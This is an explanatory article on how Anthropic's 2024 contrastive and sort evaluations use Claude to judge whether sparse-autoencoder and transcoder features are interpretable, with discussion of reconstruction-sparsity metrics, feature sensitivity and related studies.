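# Anthropic's 2024 interpretability evaluations for dictionary learning

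## Why reconstruction and sparsity were not enough to judge a sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that express a neural network's internal activity as combinations of a few items from a large learned set. Researchers apply it to language models in the hope that each item will match something a person can recognise, such as a landmark or a bug in computer code. Interpretability evaluations test whether the items do. Two short notes on such tests appeared in the August 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, an informal bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team. They deal with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common tool for dictionary learning. By mid-2024 researchers were inventing new kinds of SAE every few weeks and comparing them mainly on reconstruction and sparsity, neither of which measures whether a person can understand the result.

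### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list layer by layer. Reading activations one at a time rarely helps, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. This is thought to work because only a few concepts are present at any moment. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

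It is a small network with two layers. Write x for the model's activation vector at one token and one place in the model. The first layer, the encoder, computes

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

where E is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector h is usually many times longer than x. Each of its entries is the activation strength of one feature, and for any given token nearly all of them are zero. The second layer, the decoder, uses the few nonzero entries to rebuild the original:

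x̂ = Dh + c

Each column of the learned matrix D is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant vector c. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

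Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a large body of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The term ‖h‖₁, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature activations. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Halving h and doubling D halves the penalty without changing x̂ or making h any sparser. To prevent this, some researchers fix every column of D at length one, while the recipe in the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its column. An SAE with this encoder and this penalty is the standard or "vanilla" kind.

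Researchers want to keep the number of active features low, but each feature's contribution to that count jumps from 0 to 1 when it switches on, and ordinary gradient-based training cannot work with a jump. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the activations instead. This makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are active, a bias called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a single feature whose correct strength is 1. If h is the SAE's estimate of that strength and the penalty's weight λ is 1, the loss is (1 − h)² + h, which is lowest at h = 1/2. The trained SAE therefore underestimates the feature by half, even though h = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. Much of the new work in 2024 tried to remove this bias.

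### The curve on which new designs competed

To compare SAEs, researchers measured L0, the average number of features active per token, and the reconstruction error, usually as mean squared error (MSE). Lower is better for both, and the two pull against each other. Figures from the April *Circuits Updates* show how strongly. They come from three vanilla SAEs with 131,072 features each, which Anthropic trained on a small four-layer language model, changing only λ:

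| λ | L0 | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 |

Such points trace a curve when error is plotted against sparsity. A new design counts as a Pareto improvement if it has less error than the old one at every level of sparsity.

Within a few months, researchers argued for several new designs this way. Gated SAEs use separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strongly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they needed about half as many active features for comparable fidelity. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the L1 penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*,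 along with a way to train on L0 itself. They reported the best fidelity yet at a given sparsity on the model Gemma 2 9B.

Some of these papers replace MSE with "loss recovered". The researcher runs the language model with x̂ in place of x, measures how much worse it gets at predicting the next token, and scales the result so that a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and deleting the activations scores 0%. Deletion harms prediction so much that even a mediocre reconstruction can score well. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with it inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

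### Why a better curve need not mean clearer features

Both axes of the curve, reconstruction and sparsity, can be measured without anyone looking at a feature. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can go wrong in a footnote, where the dictionary is infinitely large and exactly one feature may be active at a time. The SAE can then hold a separate feature for every activation vector the model could produce. Reconstruction is perfect and L0 is 1, so no design could beat it on the curve, but it is only a lookup table. Two sentences about the same bridge produce slightly different activations and so get two unrelated features, and nothing in the dictionary records what they have in common.

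Real dictionaries are finite, so nobody trains this SAE by accident. But the example shows that an SAE can do better on the reconstruction-sparsity curve without being a better SAE. It is also a reason to be careful when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because some of a larger dictionary's lower error comes from its size alone.

In the August notes, Anthropic's researchers write that the new variants beat vanilla SAEs on L0 and MSE, but might do so "only because they more directly optimize L0" than the L1 penalty does. L0 counts a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one, and vanilla SAEs tend to leave many features weakly active, which raises L0 but barely improves reconstruction. A design that sets those weak activations to zero will have a much lower L0 at almost the same error, but the strong activations, which people look at when they interpret a feature, may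 be no clearer than before. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that pruning of this kind might close part of the gap between vanilla and Gated SAEs. L0 can also change for reasons unrelated to design. Anthropic had seen cases where training for twice as long with half as many features changed MSE and the L1 term by under 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

However, some evidence suggests that the Gated SAE also learned better directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained vanilla SAE and corrected only the strengths of its active features, which recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. But that advantage was still measured by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. When the same team asked people to rate 342 features without knowing which design each came from, Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence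 interval from 0 to 0.26. There were few raters, so the result does not settle much, but it makes it unlikely that halving L0 had made the features dramatically easier to understand.

An SAE can improve on both reconstruction and sparsity while its features become harder to interpret. The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes an attempt to fix shrinkage with a penalty based on the tanh function, which pushes weak activations towards zero as L1 does but levels off for strong ones. The resulting SAEs were a Pareto improvement on L0 and loss recovered, "often by a wide margin", but their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to features that were active far too often, in some cases on more than 10% of the data, and could not get rid of them. The problem had gone by August, probably because of other changes in how the team trained SAEs.

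Later work made the same point under controlled conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the matching dictionary size and L0. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, where some directions occur much more often than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction and sparsity therefore differed about fivefold in the share of true directions they recovered. Random directions in a 100-dimensional space are a crude model of a language model, but SAEs are supposed to work on this kind of data.

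Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real model, which is why the field relied on the sparsity-fidelity curve. Templeton and colleagues say that among the main limitations of their work, the loss is only a proxy for interpretability, and they had no principled way to decide how much error to accept for how much sparsity. They still found the proxy useful, since at a sensible λ their low-loss dictionaries tended to have interpretable features. In *SAEBench*, a later benchmark suite, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) reasonably describe the curve as "necessary but not sufficient". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) still describes a field that advances by small design changes, each defended on proxy metrics, and warns that noisy proxies lead researchers to spend effort on changes that only look like progress.

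### What researchers proposed instead

In mid-2024, several groups looked for better ways to evaluate SAEs. One was to build a good dictionary by hand for a narrow task and measure how close an SAE comes to it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) did this for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Swapping one feature for another in the hand-built dictionary could change which name the model represented, whereas with SAEs trained on ordinary web text, it often took changes to 32 or more features to have a measurable effect.

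Researchers could also test SAEs in a domain where the right answers are known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello and checked whether features matched facts about the board, such as a knight on f3. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features scored equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones captured more of the board state.

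Both approaches need someone to decide in advance which concepts should be present, and neither carries over easily to the millions of features in an SAE trained on general text. The tests in the August notes need no such list. The first note, "Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning", by Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly and edited by Adly Templeton, describes two tests in which Claude reads text snippets that activate a feature and then predicts when that feature will be active. "Interpretability Evals Case Study", by Templeton, Conerly, Lindsey, Cunningham and Andrew Persic, uses the tests to compare six kinds of SAE.

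The bulletin asks readers to treat its contents, including these evaluations, like a colleague's few minutes of remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly add that their tests are not comprehensive and capture only one notion of interpretability, which they call "a nebulous concept". They expected that fully assessing an SAE's quality would require a varied set of evaluations.

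It is easy to mistake these tests for downstream tasks, and they are something else. A downstream task is a job that someone does with the features: classifying text, removing dangerous knowledge from a model, steering its behaviour. The August tests stop at prediction. Claude reads examples, makes a guess, and the score is the share of guesses that are right. Nobody changes the model under study or puts its features to any use. (The phrase "downstream loss", which Gao and colleagues use, is different again. It refers to how well the model predicts text after an SAE's reconstruction has replaced its activations.)

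A feature can be easy to interpret but of little use for controlling a model, or the reverse. Makelov and colleagues tested control separately from interpretability, partly because features that no human can interpret might still be good for editing a model. In April, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey had raised the concern that features which make sense to people may not be the abstractions the model computes with. His preliminary experiments suggested that features do influence the model more than chance would predict, but a test of Claude's guesses cannot check this for any particular feature.

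## How the contrastive and sort tests work

Both tests in the August note give Claude a choice between two answers. Claude first reads dataset snippets that activate a feature, with the activation strength beside each of the most active tokens. In the contrastive eval, it then guesses which of two sentences activated the feature. In the sort eval, it reads snippets for two features and guesses which feature a new snippet activated. Anthropic's researchers used both tests again in 2025, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) briefly restates the procedures.

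### The contrastive eval

The idea came from a way of searching for features. Someone who wants a feature for sarcasm can write two sentences that differ only in sarcasm and look for features active on one but not the other. Any such feature should reflect something about the difference. Anthropic's researchers often found that it did not. A feature they had taken to stand for flowers might be active on a description of one kind of flower and silent on a description of another. Either the feature does not match any concept a person would recognise, or they had read it too loosely and it stands for something narrower than flowers. The contrastive eval measures how often this happens:

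1. The researchers take a concept from a fixed list of about a hundred, which runs from apples and anthrax to survivorship bias and imbalanced parentheses in code.
2. Claude writes two sentences. The first involves the concept. The second leaves it out but otherwise stays as close as possible to the first in content, wording and structure.
3. The researchers run both sentences through the model under study and its SAE, and keep every feature that is active on exactly one of them.
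4. For each of these features, Claude sees the feature's dataset examples and the two sentences, but not the name of the concept. It reasons step by step and names the sentence it thinks activated the feature, guessing if it has to.
5. The score is the share of correct answers.

Exactly one of the two answers is right, so the baseline is 50%, the expected score from random guessing. As a rough guide, if Claude recognises a share p of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is p + (1 − p)/2, so a score of 75% would correspond to recognising half of them.

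In an invented example of the flower problem lowering the score, the concept is the colour blue, and Claude writes "A blue cornflower stood in the vase" and "A red poppy stood in the vase". The supposed flower feature is active only on the first. Because its dataset examples are all about flowers and both sentences mention one, Claude can only guess which sentence activates it. The test works because the sentences are so alike. If the second had been about tax law, Claude could have answered correctly from "flowers" alone, and the test would not have shown that the feature ignores poppies.

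The features in the test don't have to be related to the concept on the list. A feature for poppies would also qualify here, since it is active only on the second sentence. But the list still affects which features come up, so a feature for a subject far from all hundred concepts may never be tested. A wrong answer could mean either that the feature was imprecise or that Claude misread its examples, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

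### Two averages and the problem of weak activations

Anthropic's researchers averaged the answers in two ways. The raw score counts every answer equally. The weighted score counts an answer for more if the feature was strongly active. To get the weight, they divide the feature's activation on the sentence by its highest activation anywhere in the SAE's training data, which usually gives a number between 0 and 1. If aᵢ is the weight of answer i, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the weighted score is

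Σ aᵢcᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Suppose three answers have weights 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and Claude gets only the third one wrong. The raw score is 2/3, or 67%, and the weighted score is 1.4/1.5, or 93%. If Claude instead gets only the first one wrong, the raw score is still 67%, but the weighted score falls to 0.6/1.5, or 40%.

A good reason to weight by activation is that a feature contributes to the SAE's reconstruction in proportion to its activation. But weak activations are numerous and tend to be less specific. Ameisen and colleagues note that small activations are often polysemantic, meaning that they mix unrelated meanings. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's very strong activations, the only ones that the label fits, make up under 10% of the total.

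Weighting scores by activation can hide poor results on weak activations. Suppose Claude is always right about a feature when its normalised activation is 0.9, but only one activation in ten is that strong. The other nine are at 0.1, and on those Claude is right half the time. The raw score is 55%, close to chance, but the weighted score is 75%.

The raw score can also be misleading when researchers compare SAE designs. A design that prunes weak activations removes the hardest cases from the test, so its raw score can rise even if its features are no better. The weighted score is less sensitive to this pruning.

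### The sort eval

The sort eval reverses the contrastive eval by using one piece of text and two features. The researchers pick two features and collect the dataset examples that activate each most strongly. They then take another dataset snippet that activates only one of the two. They show Claude both sets of examples and the snippet, and ask which feature the snippet is more likely to activate. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

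One of the test's two aims is to check that a feature has a single meaning. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the word "rhythm", on Michael Jordan and on several other unrelated things. If its strongest examples were all about rhythm, they would not help Claude match a snippet about Jordan to the feature. If a feature has one meaning, its strongest examples should be much like its other examples.

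The other aim is to test whether Claude can tell related features apart. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that SAEs contain clusters of features that seem to represent nearly the same concept but are active in different contexts. Fully understanding one of these features requires being able to say how it differs from the others in its cluster.

How well the test serves the second aim depends on how the researchers choose the pair of features. In a dictionary of hundreds of thousands of features, two picked at random will almost never be related. One might concern bridges and the other errors in computer code, and a vague idea of each is enough to sort a new snippet. Two features from the same cluster are much harder to tell apart. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Someone who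 thought it was active on every "stop" would still sort snippets correctly nearly every time if the other feature were picked at random, but would fail if the other feature were for "stop" in some other context.

Researchers can find similar features to compare by looking for those with nearly the same direction in the SAE's decoder. EleutherAI tried using this method to find hard counterexamples but left the results in an appendix, because the method did not properly account for features that are active together. *Circuit Tracing* describes the sort eval only with randomly sampled pairs. A high score on those pairs is therefore reasonable evidence that features have consistent meanings, but weak evidence that anyone could tell a feature from similar ones.

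### Scoring the feature or scoring an explanation

Most automated interpretability methods add a step in which a language model first describes the feature in words. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 snippets that activated a feature and had it write a short explanation. They then gave a scoring model the explanation and new snippets, but not the original examples. In the "detection" test, the scoring model picked which snippets activated the feature. In the "fuzzing" test, some tokens in each snippet were marked, and the model judged whether they were the tokens that activated the feature. Each feature was tested on 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets, so guessing would score about 0.50. The median feature scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while randomly assigned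 explanations scored 0.51 on both.

A written explanation is useful in itself, since a person can search through a million labels but not through a million sets of snippets. As a measure of the feature it is less direct, because a low score can mean an unclear feature or just a bad sentence. Two of the features that Paulo and colleagues describe show how large the effect can be:

| Feature active on | Detection score, explanation from strongest examples | Detection score, explanation from examples of all strengths |
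|---|---|---|
| "buffer", but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Food and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.54 |

For the first feature, the strongest examples were all about buffers, and the explanation left out the television show. For the second, the broader sample led the explaining model to write a vague explanation about prepositions and articles. The features were the same in both columns.

Anthropic's tests don't use a one-sentence description of the feature, but they still depend on which examples are chosen. The sort eval shows Claude only the strongest examples, so Claude would probably sort a snippet about Buffy incorrectly. That error is arguably the right result, because the test is meant to catch features with more than one meaning.

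Neither approach fairly scores a feature that is better understood by what it makes the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6. Anthropic's two tests would probably score it too low as well, because Claude sees the text that comes before the feature's effect but not the effect.

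### Later tests without explanations

About a year after the August note, Paulo and Belrose (2025), two EleutherAI researchers, also dropped the written explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, they argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can sum it up in a few words, as long as a person can tell text that activates it from text that does not. In their main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five snippets, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that does not, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

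The researchers who designed the test also did it themselves, for 56 features from SAEs trained on a very small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.85 and were mostly a little lower, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for people. This is fairly good evidence that a language model can replace a person in tests of this kind, including Anthropic's, although the sample is small and the human judges had designed the test.

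However, these scores depend heavily on the language model used as the judge, as well as on the feature. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely better than chance, on features that people and larger models could often interpret. For the August comparison, Anthropic's researchers used Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, so their scores may well understate how clear the features are.

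Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that takes less compute. A tiny model turns each snippet into a list of numbers, and the score depends on whether a feature's snippets are more similar to each other than to other text. The test is fast, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for intruder detection by a large language model. They suspect that the numbers reflect the whole snippet and give too little weight to the token on which the feature is active.

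Intruder detection also reveals more about weak activations than Anthropic's two averages do. In each test, the four activating snippets come from a single tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength, so the researchers can score each tenth separately. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest, so weak activations are harder to interpret but still meaningful.

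In a further experiment, all five snippets activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak snippet among very strong ones 51% of the time. When most of the snippets were weak, it almost never beat chance, and it did worse than chance at finding a strong snippet among them. Strong snippets probably share something that a weak one lacks, while weak snippets have too little in common for an intruder to stand out. If most features only marked a single concept as present or absent, strength would have made no difference. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore fit the weaker ones badly, and the weighted score makes this mismatch harder to notice.

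Intruder detection is easier than the contrastive eval in one respect. The intruder is a snippet that activates other features and is usually about a different subject, while the wrong answer in the contrastive eval is a near copy of the right one.

### Features that stay silent when they should be active

A month before the August note, Anthropic's Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson distinguished a feature's specificity from its sensitivity in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the team publishes its research. Specificity is the probability that a concept is present, given that the feature is active. Sensitivity is the probability that the feature is active, given that the concept is present. Dataset examples are good evidence of specificity, but they cannot be used to measure sensitivity, because the feature was active in all of them.

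To measure sensitivity, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets for each of four concepts that they had previously matched to features. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely in the snippets to study. The features for the other three concepts (neuroscience, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions) were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. For example, Claude rated a passage on how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing 10 out of 10 for relevance to neuroscience, but the neuroscience feature was inactive on it.

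This result depends on the labels. "Neuroscience" may be too broad a label for a feature with a narrower role, in which case the label is at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by not using labels. For each feature, they collect 15 short activating snippets and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts that resemble them and vary in the same ways. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

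The most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But among the 1,347 features that looked almost perfectly clear from their examples (an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9), 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on no more than a fifth. Sensitivity and interpretability had a correlation of only 0.24, so a researcher cannot infer one from the other.

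Some texts may have failed to activate their features because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 of the failed texts with real activating snippets and with texts written for other features, and asked human judges to rate them without knowing which was which. The judges called 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real snippets indistinguishable from the feature's own examples. Some of the failures may still be artefacts. Of eight features that looked clear but had a sensitivity of zero, three may have failed because the new texts opened with the key word, so the feature had no context before it.

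The figures of 6% and 2% also cover only some of the features. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare and those that often stopped activating when they shortened the surrounding text. This removed nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled from the million-feature SAE. The remaining features are the common and simple ones, and nobody knows whether the excluded ones are better or worse.

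The contrastive eval can detect part of this failure. Its motivating example, the flower feature that ignores some flowers, is a case of low sensitivity. But the test includes a feature only if it is active on exactly one of the two sentences, and this rule excludes many of the failures:

| Sentences that mention a flower | Sentences that activate the "flower" feature | Result in the contrastive eval |
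|---|---|---|
| One | The same one | Claude should be right |
| Both | One | Claude has to guess |
| One | Neither | Not tested |
| Both | Neither | Not tested |

Low sensitivity lowers the score only in the second row. In the last two rows the feature misses every flower mentioned, and the score does not change. Suppose a feature responds to each flower sentence independently with probability s. When both sentences mention a flower, it is active on exactly one of them with probability 2s(1 − s). This is 18% whether s is 0.9 or 0.1, so a feature that misses nine flowers in ten does no worse on these pairs than one that misses one in ten. In practice the two sentences are nearly identical, so a feature that does not respond to one because of its style or setting will probably not respond to the other either, and then it drops out of the test.

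The sort eval cannot detect low sensitivity, because every snippet in it activated one of the two features. This matters most when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity fell with size in all seven SAE designs they tried, and the trend remained after they adjusted for how often features were active. A larger dictionary could therefore do better on the sort eval even though its features fail to activate on more of the text they appear to describe.

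## What the tests showed when Anthropic used them

Anthropic's researchers used the two tests to help decide whether to replace vanilla SAEs with one of the newer designs. Their August 2024 case study compares six kinds of SAE. The newer designs did better than the vanilla one, but the researchers could not use the tests to rank the newer designs against each other.

### Six designs, one training recipe

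The team trained its SAEs on a medium-sized, non-frontier model. The standard SAE had about 260,000 features and trained on 400 million tokens. For the newer designs, which came from outside groups, Anthropic's researchers applied the main change from each paper to their own training settings, without trying to reproduce the full published set-up.

Because all six designs used the same training recipe, a difference in score is more likely to come from the design than from the data or the learning rate. But the recipe may suit some designs better than others, so a poor score for an adapted version would be weak evidence about the original. If the recipe favoured any design, it was probably the vanilla SAE, which the team had used for longest, but that design still did not score best.

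### Choosing metrics that follow the loss

To decide which of their many candidate metrics to trust, the team plotted each one against evaluation loss for vanilla SAEs with different numbers of features and different amounts of training. Evaluation loss is the reconstruction loss plus the sparsity loss on evaluation data. Earlier experiments had given the team "a strong prior" that lower loss means better features, so they looked for metrics that reliably improved as the loss fell. The three they kept were the sort eval on randomly selected pairs, the contrastive eval weighted by activation, and the unweighted contrastive eval.

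The open question was whether better reconstruction and sparsity bring clearer features. The team came close to assuming that they do, because it chose its metrics by whether they agreed with a combination of reconstruction and sparsity. A metric that correctly showed features getting worse while the loss improved would have been rejected. Sensitivity might be such a metric, since Tian and colleagues later found that it falls as dictionaries grow, even though larger dictionaries normally have a lower loss.

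Experience gave the prior some support, because Templeton and colleagues' low-loss dictionaries had tended to be interpretable. But in April 2024, Anthropic's researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they lacked a "gold-standard method" of assessing a dictionary, so they had no firm way to check the prior.

A better defence is that the team relied on the link with loss only among vanilla SAEs. It is much easier to believe that a vanilla SAE improves with more features or more training than that a new design is better because its L0 is lower. A metric that cannot distinguish a barely trained SAE from a finished one is also useless for comparing designs. The team did not use evaluation loss in the later comparison between designs, where it would have been misleading because different sparsity penalties put the loss on different scales. The argument is therefore not fully circular,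 but it does extrapolate from vanilla SAEs to new designs. A metric that tracks quality among vanilla SAEs could still go wrong on something that only the new designs do, such as cutting off weak activations.

The plots were also a rough guide because the team used checkpoints from the full-length run for the shorter training lengths. They didn't adjust the schedule that lowers the learning rate at the end, so an early checkpoint is not the same as an SAE trained for that length from the start. The checkpoint at 32 million tokens, 8% of the full run, was often an outlier. Otherwise, Anthropic's researchers found that the three metrics showed "roughly consistent patterns" as the loss changed.

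### The new designs beat the old one, but not each other

The team compared designs with the same number of features and training tokens. They varied the weight of the sparsity penalty and plotted L0 and the three metrics against MSE. A design does better on these plots if Claude predicts its features more accurately at the same reconstruction error. The researchers concluded that the newer designs were better than vanilla SAEs and called this their most important finding.

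Some of the gain may come from pruning weak activations. At equal reconstruction error, this still helps a person studying the model, who has fewer confusing activations to deal with and loses no accuracy. But it is a smaller achievement than finding better directions, and the tests do not distinguish between the two.

The researchers also took the result as "validating our method of analysis". This is partly reasonable, because several groups had recommended the new designs, and if the tests had ranked them all below the vanilla SAE, either the tests or the recommendations would have been flawed. However, the result cannot be strong evidence for both the tests and the designs when both are in doubt.

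In the small blind study, people rated Gated features slightly above vanilla ones. This result is useful because it relied on neither Claude nor evaluation loss. Like Anthropic's result, it favored the new design, but it covers only one of the new designs.

Anthropic's researchers warned against reading much into the differences among the new designs, because the tests "likely do not have the resolution" to separate designs that perform so similarly. Small gaps can arise by chance. If two designs each have a true score of 75% and Claude answers 1,000 questions about each, their measured scores will differ by up to about 4 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. With 10,000 questions the range shrinks to about 1.2 points, but only if the answers are independent, and many questions in the contrastive eval share the same pair of sentences. More questions also would not reduce systematic errors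 in how Claude reads the examples.

Later work on automated interpretability supports the warning. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from two language models on four metrics. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the wording of the explanation. Together these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, on every metric and for both models. The design explained at most 11% of the variation, and in that case the corpus explained 50%.

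Much of this variation is noise in the scores of individual features, and averages are steadier. On the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But the metrics disagreed about how much the designs differed, with vanilla SAEs and the newer Matryoshka type 0.44 standard deviations apart on one metric and 0.01 apart on another. Anthropic's tests use no written explanation, so they avoid two of these four sources of noise. They are still subject to noise from the choice of corpus and the draw of examples, which mattered most on the majority of the metrics that van der Ben and colleagues studied.

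The scores did not show which of the new designs was best, so Anthropic's researchers suggested comparing how easy each design is to use, whether it still works well at larger scale, and how easily it can be used for circuit analysis, the study of how features interact to produce the model's output.

The researchers also revised their February assessment of the tanh penalty. Tanh SAEs now had about as many very frequent features as the other designs, and these features were roughly as interpretable. They did not test which change in their training recipe was responsible.

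By January 2025 the team was combining a tanh penalty with the JumpReLU activation, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. In the recipe Anthropic published that month, a feature with activation h and a decoder direction of length one adds tanh(4h) to the penalty, before the overall weight is applied. An activation of 0.1 adds 0.38, an activation of 1 adds 0.999, and an activation of 2 adds almost exactly 1. With an L1 penalty, going from 1 to 2 would double the amount added. The tanh penalty therefore comes close to counting active features and puts almost no pressure on strong ones to shrink. The researchers described the recipe as a useful starting point and had not tested each choice extensively.

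### The tests on cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues published the next use of the tests in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), applying them to transcoders. An SAE rebuilds a set of activations from those same activations. A transcoder reads the model's activations at one layer and predicts the output of that layer's MLP, a block of neurons that does part of the layer's computation. A per-layer transcoder handles only one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

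The team trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scores on both tests rose with size. Larger dictionaries also trained for longer, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from size alone. Reconstruction error fell as the scores rose, which is the relationship the team had looked for when choosing its metrics in 2024. The finding therefore suggests that the tests behave consistently on larger dictionaries, but it is weaker as independent evidence that larger dictionaries are clearer.

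On the 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoders outperformed per-layer ones on both tests, as well as on reconstruction and sparsity. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the model's own neurons, even after the researchers set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero. They tried a range of thresholds because strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones but keeping only the strong ones loses information.

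The scores then helped make other comparisons fairer. The researchers picked the threshold at which neurons scored about as well as the smallest dictionaries, then compared how well neurons and transcoders explained the model's computation. But they wrote that they still relied heavily on subjective judgement to assess interpretability.

A higher score on the tests does not necessarily mean a more faithful picture of the model. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen. The per-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other across layers, while the cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features into a much shorter path. The average path was 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, which is easier to follow. But if the model really builds up its answer through that chain, the shorter path leaves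 out part of the process.

The researchers also changed activations in the model and in their transcoder-based replica of it, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The mismatch grew over further layers and appeared to be worse for larger dictionaries. So although larger dictionaries had clearer features by the two tests, they may have reproduced slightly less accurately how a change in one part of the model affects the rest.

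### High scores from random models

Neurons are a useful baseline, but they come from a model that has learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried models that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each:

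- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation

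For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations and take the fuzzing test. On the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection scores were similar. On the smallest models, the trained version did better, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that automated interpretability could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

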